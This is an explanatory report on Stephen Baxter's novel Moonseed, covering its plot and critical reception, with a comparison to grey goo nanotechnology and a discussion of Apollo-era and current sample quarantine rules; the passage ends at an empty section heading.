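# Stephen Baxter's Moonseed (1998): a novel about a self-replicating substance that destroys the Earth

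## The novel, its author and its story

*Moonseed* is a 1998 science fiction novel by the British writer Stephen Baxter. Dust from a Moon rock gets loose in Edinburgh, turns the rock under the city into more of itself, and keeps spreading until it destroys the Earth. Some people escape to the Moon. The dust, called Moonseed, is a replicator, something living or built that makes copies of itself from the material around it. The book is both a disaster novel and hard science fiction, the branch of the genre that tries to keep to known science or plausible extensions of it. It is the last novel in Baxter's NASA trilogy, which is about the American space agency.

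### Baxter and the space programme

Baxter, a Liverpudlian born in 1957, took degrees in mathematics at Cambridge, engineering at Southampton and business administration at Henley, according to the biography on his official website. He taught maths and physics, then worked for several years in information technology. In 1991 he applied to become a cosmonaut, hoping for the guest place on the Soviet space station Mir that eventually went to Helen Sharman, but he "fell at an early hurdle". He published his first professional story in 1987 and his first novel in 1991, and has written full time since 1995.

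Much of Baxter's early fiction belongs to the Xeelee Sequence, a history of the far future in which humanity loses to far superior aliens. SF Encyclopedia's *Baxter, Stephen* ranks him with the American writers Greg Bear and Gregory Benford as perhaps the most successful modern authors at combining this galactic scale with hard science fiction. Baxter told Vector (2011), the critical journal of the British Science Fiction Association, that he prefers hard science fiction because the better a story is rooted in science, the more plausible its picture of another place or time.

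His feelings about real spaceflight were more mixed. In a 1999 interview with the reviewer Tanya Brown, reprinted on his official website, he recalled being 11 when Apollo 11 landed and believing there would be bases on Mars by 1980, as NASA was then proposing. The programme shrank during his adolescence, and he lost faith in it altogether during the long wait for the Space Shuttle. His interest revived when he happened to find an article about the Mars flights NASA had once planned for the 1980s.

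He was still scornful of what NASA was doing. In the same interview he called the International Space Station "an orbiting white elephant" and said he would scrap it and spend the money on a manned Moon base and a series of robot probes. He argued that the Moon is only three days away and that people could learn to live off the land there, especially if it has water. He called the coming century "probably the bottleneck" for humanity and said that a species that had begun to reach beyond its planet would face no limit after that. *Moonseed*, published the year before, has a fifth part called "Bottleneck", and its plot depends on whether people can live on the Moon.

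### The NASA trilogy

The two earlier books are *Voyage* (1996) and *Titan* (1997). In *Voyage*, John F. Kennedy survives the shooting in Dallas and presses America to go on to Mars, where astronauts land in 1986. In *Titan*, a crew leaves a bitterly anti-scientific United States on a one-way trip to Saturn's largest moon. *Space alternate history before For All Mankind*, a long essay in The Space Review on the three books, stresses that each has its own continuity and that they share no characters.

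*Voyage*, *Titan* and *Moonseed* are grouped together because all three deal with America's relationship to its space programme. In each, a small group of scientists and engineers has to put together a mission under pressure. The time they have shrinks from a decade and a half for the Mars flight in *Voyage* to three years for the Saturn flight in *Titan* and only months for the Moon flight in *Moonseed*. Even so, The Space Review doubts that anyone would have grouped *Moonseed* with the others had it not come out directly after them. The mission takes up the whole of *Voyage* and *Titan*, but in *Moonseed* it is one episode of a global catastrophe with a large cast, which makes the novel much closer to Baxter's later *Flood* (2008).

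Critics also disagree about whether *Moonseed* counts as alternate history. The Space Review keeps that label for *Voyage* and treats *Moonseed* as ordinary near-future fiction, set a few years after 1998. Mark Yon's 2019 SFFWorld review, *Moonseed by Stephen Baxter*, places all three books in an alternate near future. The plot gives some support to both views. Its main events take place shortly after the book's publication, but they depend on an Apollo 18 landing, a mission that NASA cancelled in reality.

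### Publication

HarperCollins published the novel in Britain in August 1998 under its Voyager imprint. Author Wars' bibliographic record for *Moonseed* lists a 534-page hardback at £16.99, with a jacket by the illustrator Chris Moore. HarperPrism published the American edition in November, and Author Wars gives its price as $24.00. SFFWorld names Gollancz as the first publisher, an easy mistake because Gollancz has published most of Baxter's novels since the early 2000s.

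In its September notice, Kirkus Reviews (1998) reported that the film rights had gone to The Bridge Production Company. No film was released, as the reviewer behind the web page *Moonseed, Stephen Baxter* told a reader who had looked for one.

### From Apollo 18 to Edinburgh

*Moonseed* (Baxter, 1998) begins about five billion years ago, with the cloud of gas and dust that became the solar system. An object with roughly the mass of Mars, the Impactor, strikes the young Earth a glancing blow, and within a century the debris has gathered into the Moon. Planetary scientists do explain the Moon by a collision of this sort, but the Impactor itself is Baxter's invention. The narrator says that human scientists will one day mistake it for a young planet. Its remains lie buried in the heart of the Moon.

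The story of Apollo 18 runs between these passages. Two astronauts, Jays Malone and Tom Barber, land near the crater Aristarchus and drive to the edge of Schröter's Valley, a channel half a mile deep cut by lava. Malone wants a sample of bedrock because earlier crews had brought back only pieces that impacts had shattered and scattered, and an intact layer would preserve a much older record. He finds a lump of dark basalt the size of a football sticking out of such a layer. As he lifts it, the dust underneath stirs. He looks again, sees nothing, and decides he has been outside too long. He stuffs a second fragment into a leg pocket and resolves not to tell Barber what he has seen. After the astronauts leave, the disturbed dust glows a soft silver.

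A scene set in Houston in 1973 foreshadows the ending. Malone, just back from the Moon, tells his ten-year-old daughter that people could live there by making metals and oxygen from its rocks and farming with the ice that may lie at its poles. She answers that she doesn't want to be a farmer.

NASA then keeps the rocks sealed for about thirty years. The main story starts on the night Venus explodes. That same night, two NASA employees, the geologist Henry Meacher and the astronaut Geena Bourne, end their marriage. Henry's planned lunar probe has just been cancelled because of budget cuts.

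Accounts of the damage to the Earth vary. The publisher's page, HarperVoyager's *The Nasa Trilogy*, says that radiation and strange particles wipe out all the crops and half the life in the oceans. Fourmilab's *Reading List* (2013) mentions "Venus ponchos", protective clothing that people need to survive. The reviewer Steven H Silver thought the explosion of Venus made little difference to anyone's life beyond leaving an interesting star in the daytime sky. In 2011 a reader complained on Goodreads' *Moonseed* that Baxter introduces the radiation and the protection against it but fails to follow the theme through, which could explain why the three accounts differ. The publisher's version is hard to take literally, because people who had lost every crop would hardly treat the later destruction of Edinburgh as an interesting news item, which is how Silver describes the reaction in London and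 elsewhere.

How the Moonseed got to Venus is less clear still. Another reader on Goodreads wrote in 2010 that unmanned probes from Earth had carried some of it there, and an unsigned plot summary online also attributes its arrival to a NASA probe. Kirkus Reviews, Silver and SFFWorld do not mention a probe, and Fourmilab says only that something in the Moon rock may have set off the explosion. The probe may well be in the novel, but two anonymous summaries are weak evidence, and the second may be based on the first.

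Henry, meanwhile, starts a new job, escorting a piece of the Apollo 18 bedrock from Houston to Edinburgh, where he is to run its analysis. On a whim, he makes a young technician, Mike Dundas, his laboratory manager, although Mike has no formal training in geology. Mike introduces Henry to his sister Jane, a shopkeeper with a son called Jack, and Henry and Jane begin a relationship that lasts through the rest of the book.

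Mike also gives Jane a small vial of dust from the sample. She lets some of it fall on Ard Tor, an extinct volcano in the middle of the city. Readers on Goodreads identify Ard Tor with a real hill, Arthur's Seat. Some summaries say that Mike drops the dust, but Silver and SFFWorld both say that Jane does. Neither means any harm, and nobody yet knows that the dust is dangerous.

### The loss of the Earth

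Where the dust landed, the ground turns into a shimmering pool that grows faster and faster. The Moonseed feeds on the old volcanic rock beneath Edinburgh, and within days eruptions overwhelm the city. It then spreads down into the mantle, the layer of hot rock under the Earth's crust, and around the world, causing earthquakes and new volcanoes. Risingshadow's *Moonseed* reproduces the jacket copy, in which hundred-foot tsunamis destroy Seattle and Vancouver, and a mother and her young son scramble for the last solid ground in the Scottish Highlands. The copy doesn't name them, but Jane and Jack fit the description, and Silver confirms that the catastrophe separates Jane from Henry.

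Henry realises before anyone else that the whole planet is at risk, and he tries to raise the alarm through Geena. He wants to go to the Moon. As SF Reviews (2022) summarises his reasoning, the Moonseed came from there, yet the Moon is still holding together, so people need to find out what, if anything, keeps it in check. American and Russian engineers improvise a flight using Russian capsules and surplus American probes.

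The crew consists of Henry, his ex-wife Geena and her current lover, the cosmonaut Arkady Berezovoy. The jacket copy again gives a different version, in which Geena sets off with a cosmonaut and only later reunites with Henry. Since Silver and SFFWorld both put all three on the mission, the copywriter probably got the plot wrong.

On the Moon, Henry finds that the Moonseed is there too. According to Kirkus Reviews, something massive is holding back its full development. The review does not identify it, but the obvious candidate from the opening chapters is the Impactor, which has been buried there since the Moon formed. Henry also theorizes that the Moonseed may be an alien technology that turns planets into spacecraft. None of this saves the Earth, but it makes the Moon the only refuge within reach, if anyone can terraform it (make it habitable) before the Earth breaks up. The search for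 lunar ice matters because settlers would need water.

Henry had a plan for this before he left. Baxter hides it from the reader until the last part of the book, as a reviewer on Hardcover complained, so the purpose of the flight is unclear for a long stretch. The Moon acquires an atmosphere, which SF Encyclopedia calls a "deus ex machina", and survivors leave for it while the Moonseed consumes the Earth. Kirkus Reviews mentions millions of refugees who will need a home, but most of humanity does not escape.

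Baxter first planned a happier ending. In a reply to a review in the trade magazine *Locus*, which Silver quotes, he said that in his original outline the humans defeat the Moonseed and save the planet, much as the heroes of Hollywood films of the time defeat a volcano or an asteroid. He dropped the idea because it would have made the Moonseed a "wimpish threat".

The story continues well past the end of the Earth. The sixth and last part is called "Nadezhda", a Russian woman's name that means hope, and the cast list includes an astronaut named Nadezhda Pour-El Meacher Dundas, a citizen of the "Lunar Federal Republic". Her surnames suggest that she descends from Henry and Jane, and her country's name suggests that the refugees' settlement has become a state. According to SFFWorld, humanity survives and eventually flourishes, in a form that nobody could have predicted from the opening chapters.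 Baxter covers this future quickly, and one Goodreads reader, who had loved the long account of the Moon flight, found the ending "heavily summarized" and sad.

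## What the Moonseed is and how it compares with grey goo

Baxter follows the survivors long after the Earth is destroyed but never settles what the Moonseed is. Silver found him "never fully clear" on what it is or how it works, and the reviewer at Fourmilab thought that some of the book's ambiguities might have no resolution. SF Encyclopedia describes the Earth as reduced to "a form of Grey Goo". Grey goo is a hypothetical mass of tiny self-copying machines that consumes its surroundings without limit. Engineers have calculated how fast such machines could spread and what would slow them down, and these calculations help show how well the description fits.

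### What it does to rock

Kirkus Reviews comes nearest to explaining how the Moonseed turns volcanic rock into a spreading pool. According to its review, the dust "infects" the rock and converts it into "novel crystalline forms using superstring energies". That is, the atoms of the basalt form an arrangement not found in natural rock. The new material includes more Moonseed, which can then convert the rock next to it.

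Superstring theory is a proposed theory of physics in which particles such as electrons are tiny vibrating strings in a space with ten dimensions. Baxter's scientists arrive at it by studying the remains of Venus. Radiation from the planet's explosion points to superstrings or to "grand unification", the merging of three of the fundamental forces into one, which physicists expect only at energies about a trillion times higher than the largest particle accelerators reach. Paul Hughes, in a review on AbeBooks, also mentions massless black holes and elementary particles as big as bacteria as clues.

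The jacket copy, which AbeBooks also carries, goes further, describing "a ten-dimensional superstring nanovirus" that turns rock into liquid and then into black holes the size of molecules. An ordinary black hole a third of a nanometre across would have a mass of about 10^17 kilograms, as much as an asteroid some 40 kilometres wide and far more than the rock in any pool in Edinburgh. Massless black holes would avoid this problem, but the mass of the rock would still have to go somewhere, presumably into energy.

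Hughes also calls the Moonseed a "geological lubricant" that lets processes which normally take millions of years happen in months. This description helps explain the early disasters. Heat and strain already in the Earth drive volcanoes and earthquakes, so a fairly small amount of Moonseed in the wrong place could cause great damage long before it had eaten much of the planet.

### Organism, machine or shipyard

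Henry's theories about the Moonseed are guesses, and Kirkus Reviews lists them with question marks. The Moonseed might be a hive organism, a colony of simple units that behaves as a single creature, like a colony of ants or bees. Or it might be alien nanotechnology, molecular-scale machinery that converts planets into spaceships.

Most critics describe the Moonseed as a machine. SF Encyclopedia calls it alien nanotechnology, as does Simon Bradshaw, whose 2011 Vector essay on the NASA trilogy describes technology that uses quantum physics "to turn rock into energy". The publisher called it "part machine, part life form", and the current description of Baxter's e-book adds the term "nano-virus". That term is loose, because a virus reproduces by taking over the machinery of a living cell, and basalt has no cells.

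Whether the Moonseed evolved or was built matters mainly for the question of its purpose. If it evolved, it need not have one, and it eats planets because ancestors that ate planets left more copies. If somebody built it, destroying the Earth may be one step in the task it was built for. Henry's spaceship theory has some logic, since a replicator that uses up a whole planet needs a way to reach the next one, but none of these critics reports that anything in the book confirms it.

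### Drexler's replicators

The American engineer K. Eric Drexler introduced the term "grey goo" in *Engines of Creation* (1986), the book that brought molecular nanotechnology to a general audience. Drexler imagined an "assembler", a machine that builds things atom by atom and could therefore build another assembler. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a 2004 survey by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, reproduces his estimate of how long this would take. The assembler's arms, tape readers and simple computer would total less than 150 million atoms, which Drexler rounded up to a billion to be safe. He assumed that the machine could place a million atoms a second, so it would copy itself in a thousand seconds, or about 17 minutes, about as fast as the quickest bacteria.

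Drexler then imagined putting one such machine in a bottle of chemicals, where the number of machines would double every thousand seconds. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, there would be more than 68 billion, and in less than two days they would outweigh the Earth. His arithmetic is correct. A billion carbon atoms weigh about 2 × 10^-17 kilograms, and getting from there to the mass of the Earth takes 138 doublings, or 38 hours. Drexler went on to say that the chemicals would run out long before then.

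Later in the book, he warned that tough artificial "bacteria" able to eat almost anything might spread like pollen and reduce the living world to dust "in a matter of days". Such machines need not be grey or gooey. He chose the name "grey goo" to make a point about value: they could outcompete all life and still be "less inspiring than a single species of crabgrass".

### What would slow grey goo down

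Drexler had shown what unlimited doubling would do, but not how long doubling could continue in the real world. That question became more pressing in April 2000, when the computer scientist Bill Joy argued in *Wired* that self-replicating technologies might be too dangerous to develop. Robert Freitas (2000) answered it with the first detailed calculation, in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*. "Ecophagy" is his word for replicators consuming the living environment.

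He began with the worst case, in which a minimal replicator of about 70 million atoms copies itself every 100 seconds without obstacles. It would convert the whole living world in roughly two hours. He then accounted for the obstacles it would face.

The Moonseed and grey goo differ first in what they consume. Freitas assumed machines built mostly of carbon in diamond-like structures, and living things are by far the best source of carbon. It makes up about 23% of living matter by weight but only 0.03% of the rocks in the crust. Unlike most rock, living matter is also fuel. The natural radioactivity of a cubic metre of rock supplies less than a millionth of a watt, and the heat flowing up through it supplies at most about four millionths. The nanomachine designs of the time needed at least 100,000 watts per cubic metre. Freitas therefore set aside the conversion of the Earth's rock as "not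 a primary concern", although this is what happens in *Moonseed*.

Waste heat is a stricter limit. Freitas adopted Drexler's estimate that building a kilogram of product in this way would release about 100 megajoules of heat, several times as much as burning a kilogram of wood. Machines working too fast would therefore overheat the material they consume. If they kept the Earth's surface just below the boiling point of water, their last doubling alone would take about twelve days, and satellites would almost certainly detect them. If they worked slowly enough to warm the Earth by only about 4°C, which Freitas took as roughly the threshold for immediate detection by climate monitoring, they would need about 20 months to finish, and he thought that was enough time to mount a defence.

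The result depends heavily on that figure of 100 megajoules. Drexler had also suggested that an extremely efficient process might need only a thousandth as much, and Freitas admitted that the last doubling could then take about 1,000 seconds without boiling anything. He replied that nobody had a design for such a process, and that machines able to digest every kind of living thing would probably be inefficient.

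He also looked at replicators that grow quietly on other material, such as methane on the seabed or carbon dioxide in the air, before consuming living things. The case closest to Baxter's is the "gray lichen", a machine that builds itself from the silicon, aluminium and iron in rock instead of carbon. It would have plenty of material but would depend on sunlight for energy. Even if it covered all the land on Earth under ideal conditions, it would take about 2.6 years to convert the top centimetre.

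Freitas still took the danger seriously enough to recommend a moratorium on free-living artificial replicators and continuous infrared surveillance of the Earth from space. By 2004 Drexler was arguing that there was no reason to build them. *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, which he wrote with Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, argues that useful nanotechnology does not need machines that roam about and copy themselves. A desktop factory with specialised machines fixed in place would be simpler and more efficient, and it would stop if anyone cut off its supplies. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) complained that fear of runaway machines had hampered sensible debate about nanotechnology and distracted people from more serious issues.

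This argument makes an accident much less likely, since a factory fixed to a desk cannot escape and take what it needs from its surroundings. It does not rule out somebody building a free-living replicator on purpose, and Phoenix and Drexler accepted that the laws of physics allow one. The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued that Drexler's assemblers could never work. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, concluded in July 2004 that self-replicating machines were too far off to concern regulators. General accounts of grey goo in late 2026 still rely largely on the papers of 2000 and 2004, and treat it as a much less likely danger than it first seemed.

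### The two side by side

| | The Moonseed | Grey goo |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Alien, whether it evolved or somebody built it | Human engineering |
| Food | Rock, beginning with old volcanic basalt | Living matter, mainly for its carbon |
| Energy | Unknown physics involving superstrings | The chemical energy in its food, or sunlight |
| Purpose | Unknown, possibly to build spaceships | None beyond copying, unless somebody makes a weapon |
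| Accident or design | People release it by accident; it may have a designer | A laboratory accident in Drexler's warning; Freitas thought it would take deliberate work |

The last row shows the closest match between Baxter's plot and the original fear. Drexler warned in 1986 that grey goo could come from a simple laboratory accident, and the catastrophe in Edinburgh begins when a technician, Mike, gives his sister Jane a vial of dust. But Mike and Jane only release the Moonseed. Freitas thought that a replicator able to eat the living world was very unlikely to arise by accident alone, because it would be so difficult to design. In the novel, any design work was finished before humans existed. The 2004 argument wouldn't help Baxter's characters either, because engineers who decide not to build a replicator are still not protected from one that arrives in a box of Moon rocks.

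### How fast could it eat the Earth?

The web review *Moonseed, Stephen Baxter* describes the Edinburgh pool as growing exponentially, which means it doubles in size over a fixed period, called the doubling time. The reviews do not give a doubling time, so the calculations here are this report's own estimates.

Suppose Jane drops one gram. The Earth has a mass of about 6 × 10^27 grams, and 2^92 is about 5 × 10^27, so the gram would match the Earth's mass after about 92 doublings. That would take about three months at one doubling a day, or about 26 hours at Drexler's rate of one doubling every thousand seconds.

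Neither figure is realistic, because a replicator can copy itself only if it is touching fresh rock. Most of the Moonseed is soon surrounded by other Moonseed, so only the outer edge keeps feeding, and growth depends on how fast that edge moves. Freitas makes the same point about machines that can work only at the perimeter. If the edge advances at a steady speed in every direction, the volume grows with the cube of the time, and each doubling takes longer than the last. After a year, the next doubling would take about 95 days.

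The centre of the Earth is 6,371 kilometres down. To get there in a year, the Moonseed's edge has to travel about 17 kilometres a day, or 20 centimetres a second. That is slower than walking pace, but very fast for something that has to rebuild solid rock as it goes. If the feeding layer is one metre thick, it must copy itself every five seconds. Freitas considered 100 seconds a reasonable minimum copying time for a machine far too small to see.

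Eruptions could speed the spread by throwing Moonseed across the oceans and starting new pools. That would shorten the time needed to cover the surface, but not the time needed to reach the Earth's centre, which is about as far from Seattle as from Edinburgh. The interior is also very hot. Freitas put the temperature limit for any plausible nanomachine at about 2,000 kelvin. He estimated that the Earth reaches that temperature about 120 kilometres down, less than 2% of the way to the centre.

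### Where does the energy come from?

Venus is a harder problem, because destroying a planet means lifting all of it out of its own gravity. For a ball of uniform density, this takes an energy of 3GM²/5R, where G is the gravitational constant, M the planet's mass and R its radius. Venus has a mass of 4.87 × 10^24 kilograms and a radius of 6,052 kilometres, which gives about 1.6 × 10^32 joules. The real figure is somewhat higher, because Venus is denser towards the middle. This is again an independent calculation, but it is fairly close to the one figure in the reviews. Hughes compares the explosion to a thousand billion times the world's nuclear arsenal, which would match if the arsenal came to about 37,000 megatons of TNT. The real arsenal in the 1990s was several times smaller, so Hughes's comparison implies an energy several times lower than the calculated one.

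Divided by the mass of Venus, the energy comes to about 32 megajoules per kilogram, nearly eight times what TNT releases. Chemical reactions in rock cannot supply this much. Most rock has already combined with as much oxygen as it can hold, so it is more like ash than fuel. The best-known exception is iron that can still take up more oxygen, but Freitas gives its yield as 0.75 megajoules per kilogram, about a fortieth of what is needed. Even a much better fuel, such as fat, would not release enough. Burning a kilogram of fat releases 39 megajoules but uses nearly three kilograms of oxygen, so a planet made of fat and oxygen in the right proportions would release only about 10 megajoules per kilogram.

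Turning mass directly into energy would release more than enough to break Venus apart. By Einstein's E = mc², the Moonseed would have to convert only about one part in 2.8 billion of the planet, equivalent to a block of rock roughly eight kilometres on each side. Bradshaw's phrase about turning rock into energy therefore fits the plot best. The talk of superstrings is there to make this sound possible, but no known physics would let a speck of dust do it to ordinary rock.

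The same source of energy would have to drive the Moonseed's spread through the Earth. If making a kilogram of Moonseed took as much energy as Freitas assumed for a kilogram of nanomachines, converting the whole planet would release more than twice the energy needed to blow it apart, so the Earth would break up before the Moonseed had converted all of it.

"Grey goo" fairly describes what people in Edinburgh would see, a spreading mass that makes more of itself out of whatever it touches, but it is misleading about how the Moonseed works. Drexler and Freitas were writing about machines that obey known chemistry, and by Freitas's figures such machines would eat rock very slowly. Two and a half years after Jane dropped the dust, they would have got about a centimetre into Ard Tor.

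## Why nothing stops it, and what institutions do

The Moonseed overwhelms Edinburgh within days, and by the time Henry understands what it is doing, it is too deep for any tool to reach. Machines as slow as Freitas's would give people years to dig them out.

### Out of reach

Jays Malone, the first person who could have raised the alarm, saw the dust stir on the Moon and kept quiet. NASA then put the rocks in what Silver calls decontamination units, and nothing happened for as long as they stayed there. This is the only precaution in the novel that works, though nobody at NASA knew what the units were containing. The British blurb, carried by AbeBooks, describes the rock as deadly once it is "at last exposed to daylight". Malone had already carried the rock across the Moon in bright sunshine, so a lack of daylight doesn't seem to explain the quiet decades, and the phrase may mean only that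 somebody took the rock out of storage.

The explosion of Venus is another missed warning. Physicists observing it from a distance are puzzled, and they have no reason to connect the strange radiation with a rock in Houston. According to a blog review, *Stephen Baxter Moonseed (1998)* (2013), people understand what happened to Venus only when the outbreak has turned Scotland into a huge active volcano.

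Jane spilled the dust in an especially bad place, an extinct volcano. Extinct volcanoes still have vents, the channels that once carried lava to the surface and later filled with hard rock. According to Fourmilab, the Moonseed spreads through the vents around Edinburgh. These lead downwards, so it can feed on rock all the way into the crust while people above see only the pool at the top. A firebreak stops a forest fire by removing its fuel, but the Moonseed's fuel is the ground itself, so a trench would have to go deeper than the deepest mines, which reach about four kilometres.

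Eruptions follow because, as the critic David Langford explains in a short review, the Moonseed turns ancient mountains to dust and uncovers the magma below. In reality there is no magma under Edinburgh, whose volcano died more than 300 million years ago. But the idea is not absurd, because the weight above hot mantle rock helps keep it solid, and some of it can melt if the pressure falls far enough. Langford compares the eruptions that spread the Moonseed around the world to Krakatoa, the Indonesian volcano that exploded in 1883 and threw up dust that circled the Earth in about two weeks. Even a country that had somehow cleared its own outbreak could then be infected again by falling ash.

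Nobody knows how to kill the Moonseed. In the American jacket copy on AbeBooks, Henry and a colleague, Blue Ishiguro, race to "cut off the virus", but the reviewers describe no method that works. Henry can't be sure whether he is fighting an organism or a machine, so it is hard to guess what might poison it or switch it off. The reviewer at SF Reviews would have had him build a gadget to neutralise it within a hundred pages.

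### What Henry finds on the Moon

Henry's best clue is that the Moon still exists. The opening chapters imply that the Moonseed has been in the lunar bedrock for about four billion years. The Moon has only about an eightieth of the Earth's mass, so something that can destroy the Earth should have destroyed the Moon long ago.

He finds that the Moon is infected but that, according to Kirkus Reviews, "something massive is inhibiting its full development". If this is the Impactor, it would also explain why the Earth has no such protection. Baxter traps the Impactor's remains at the Moon's centre, whereas in the usual scientific account of the Moon's origin, most of the colliding body ended up inside the Earth. Only part of the Impactor can be there, because Baxter gives it about the mass of Mars, nearly nine times that of the Moon, but that part seems to be enough to hold back the infection.

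To turn this into a cure, Henry would have to work out what the buried object does to the Moonseed and reproduce it on Earth, or else fetch a piece from under more than a thousand kilometres of rock. The object also does not destroy the Moonseed. The dust still stirs when Malone disturbs it, and a little of it can still ruin a planet if someone takes it off the Moon. People can therefore benefit from the protection only by living on the Moon, where they will be settling on infected ground and relying on something that none of them controls.

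### The pace of the destruction

The flight takes months to prepare, so the Earth has to last for months. Gary K. Wolfe, who reviewed the book for *Locus*, noticed how convenient this was. In a reply that Silver quotes, Baxter conceded that Wolfe was "exactly right" and that the Moonseed was there only to eat the planet slowly enough for people to do something about it. In the 1999 interview on his official website, Baxter named Wolfe as probably his favourite critic, one who did not always give him rave reviews but had clearly read the books with care.

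In the same reply, Baxter compared his abandoned outline, in which the humans win, to Tommy Lee Jones beating a volcano (*Volcano*, 1997) and Bruce Willis beating an asteroid (*Armageddon*, which opened in America a month before the novel came out). He dropped the happy ending but kept the Moonseed's convenient speed.

A novelist writing about a runaway replicator has to choose how fast it spreads. At the copying rate Drexler imagined, the Earth would be gone in less than two days and the characters could only watch. If the process took ten thousand years, nobody alive would need to build a rocket. A novel about engineers under pressure needs a speed in between. According to Fourmilab, Baxter's main narrative spans only a few years.

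A single speed can explain why the Moonseed takes a city in days but needs much longer for the planet, so the difference is less of a cheat than it seems. If its feeding edge moved outwards at a steady five kilometres a day, it would cover most of Edinburgh in a day or two but take about three and a half years to reach the centre of the Earth. Wolfe is still right that the speed suits the plot, although the same is true of the volcano and the asteroid, which also leave the heroes just enough time. Baxter's characters use their time to get some people out.

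### The laboratory

People carry the dust out of the laboratory, though Kirkus Reviews describes it as escaping. NASA releases the rock to Edinburgh, where the university is, according to the British blurb, the only place that will take Henry. He puts an untrained technician in charge of the laboratory, and the technician gives some of the dust to his sister. Such lapses are fairly ordinary. NASA's inspector general reported in 2011 that more than 500 samples of Moon rock, meteorites and other material from space had gone missing since 1970.

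The real Apollo quarantine would have been little help. The Apollo 11 crew spent 21 days in isolation in case they had picked up lunar microbes (Gizmodo, *Biologists Want NASA to Build a Quarantine Lab for Alien Germs*). In a 2023 paper in the history journal *Isis*, the environmental historian Dagomar Degroot showed that these precautions were inadequate, and Scoles writes in *Cosmic luck* that few people had known how inadequate. The capsule vented its air on the way down, and the recovery team opened it at sea, so any microbes could have escaped (IFLScience, *After returning from the moon the Apollo 11 crew quarantined*). Degroot concluded that the quarantine "looked like a success only because it was not needed". NASA dropped it after Apollo 14, four missions before the fictional Apollo 18. Even if it had still been in place, it would probably have missed the Moonseed, because its tests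 were designed to detect harm to living things.

Today's rules have the same gap. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires states to avoid damaging the Earth's environment when they bring samples home, according to planetary protection guidance from the international Committee on Space Research (COSPAR, 2024). COSPAR (2025) allows unrestricted return from bodies that scientists believe to be lifeless and restricts it from all others. The Moon counts as lifeless, so a new lump of bedrock from Aristarchus would need no containment. Mars samples do need it, and China plans a laboratory to sterilise, open and test the ones it expects around 2031, according to Xinhua's *China to build planetary protection lab for Mars sample-return mission* (2026). Gizmodo describes a campaign for NASA to build a quarantine laboratory on the Moon, which would be the right place for one in Baxter's novel.

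### The evacuation of Scotland

A large share of Baxter's characters belong to the British authorities. His list of characters includes a constable, a superintendent and a chief constable, an Emergency Planning Officer, and the manager of a rest centre in Musselburgh, just east of Edinburgh. Above them are the Prime Minister, the Home Secretary and the Environment Secretary.

Silver writes that most of the emergency plans used in Edinburgh date from the Second World War and are hopelessly inadequate, and he counts the need for better ones among the novel's main ideas. Baxter's criticism had some basis, since British emergency planning rested until 2004 on the Civil Defence Act of 1948, a law about protecting civilians from enemy attack. The wartime method was to move people out of the cities. In September 1939 about 1.5 million people, mostly children and mothers, left for the countryside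 in a few days. They were safer there because the bombers were expected to attack cities, but the Moonseed will reach the countryside too.

Ministers also have to decide whom to believe. Henry is the only person who fully understands the danger, and Silver finds even his warnings low-key. Henry is also not an ideal messenger, because NASA has cancelled his project, he has only just arrived in Scotland, and the disaster began with a sample in his care. He ends up trying to reach the authorities through his ex-wife at NASA, while London treats the loss of Edinburgh as an interesting news story.

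In his essay on the trilogy, published in Vector and later in The Space Review, Simon Bradshaw describes the official response as ineffectual, especially in Britain, and the hope of escape as coming from a "visionary clique's engineering project". He finds the same pattern in Baxter's *Flood* (2008), in which the sea rises over the whole world. Both novels also move around the globe from one disaster to the next and open with a list of their large casts.

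However, Baxter seems to have developed the two books in opposite orders. He told Vector that *Flood* began with the idea for its sequel, *Ark*, about a forty-year space voyage. The travellers needed something to flee from, so he asked what would happen if there were no high ground left. To judge from the abandoned outline, he began *Moonseed* with the disaster and only later decided that people could not stop it.

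Silver objects that the disaster is too calm. The evacuation of Scotland is orderly apart from a few fights, and he never felt any panic or fear. This does not contradict Bradshaw, since officials can be useless while the public behaves well. The calm may not be a fault either, because sociologists who study disasters have found that mass panic is rare and that people usually help one another. It is harder to explain how so many people get away smoothly under plans that don't work. London's indifference is harder still to believe, because people there have recently seen a planet explode. The calm does not seem to last, as the 2013 blog review lists the breakdown of society among the book's miseries.

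### A Moon flight in months

Henry's Moon mission is prepared in months, whereas Apollo took eight years to get from John F. Kennedy's speech to the first landing. Silver explains that Baxter combines Shuttle and Apollo technology with the Soyuz, the Russian crew capsule. Kirkus Reviews attributes the need for Russian hardware to a "rundown NASA". Langford admired the "hair-raising descent" in a lander so basic that it makes Apollo's look luxurious. Other countries do much less, and SFFWorld notes that the Indians and the Chinese are mentioned only briefly.

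The partnership between Russia and America was topical, because the two countries launched the first two pieces of the International Space Station within months of the book's publication. Baxter considered the station a waste of money and wanted to scrap it, but his cast list describes Geena and Arkady, two of the three members of his Moon crew, as Space Station astronauts.

Bradshaw thinks the mission shows NASA's culture at its best, and compares it to Apollo 13, when engineers on the ground improvised ways to bring home a crippled spacecraft. But in the passage he quotes from the novel, Henry reflects that NASA had never launched astronauts without rehearsing every step, and that "making it up as they went along" was alien to the agency. Even the Apollo 13 engineers relied on rehearsal, because they had spent years practising for other emergencies. Henry's mission has talented people but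 lacks that preparation. The choice of crew reflects this, since apparently nobody considered before launch whether Henry should fly to the Moon with his ex-wife and her lover.

### Room for a few

If the worst happens, Henry plans to take the Earth's displaced peoples to the Moon. The British blurb's phrase "damage limitation" is fair, while SF Encyclopedia calls the evacuation "wildly unlikely". A Soyuz carries three people, so moving a million would take more than 330,000 launches. By 1998, only about 400 people had been to space.

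Air is a bigger difficulty. The Moon's gravity is about a sixth of the Earth's, so it takes six times as much air above each square metre to produce the same pressure. Covering the whole Moon at the Earth's sea-level pressure would take about 2.4 million billion tonnes of gas, nearly half the mass of the Earth's atmosphere. In September 1998, scientists working on NASA's Lunar Prospector probe estimated that the Moon's poles might hold up to six billion tonnes of ice. Even if settlers could turn all of it into air, it would supply only about one part in 400,000 of what they needed. Lunar rock contains far more oxygen, but extracting it takes a great deal of energy. Desperate engineers might reasonably be expected to build a few sealed shelters, but it is implausible that people could breathe in the open within a few years.

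### The bottleneck

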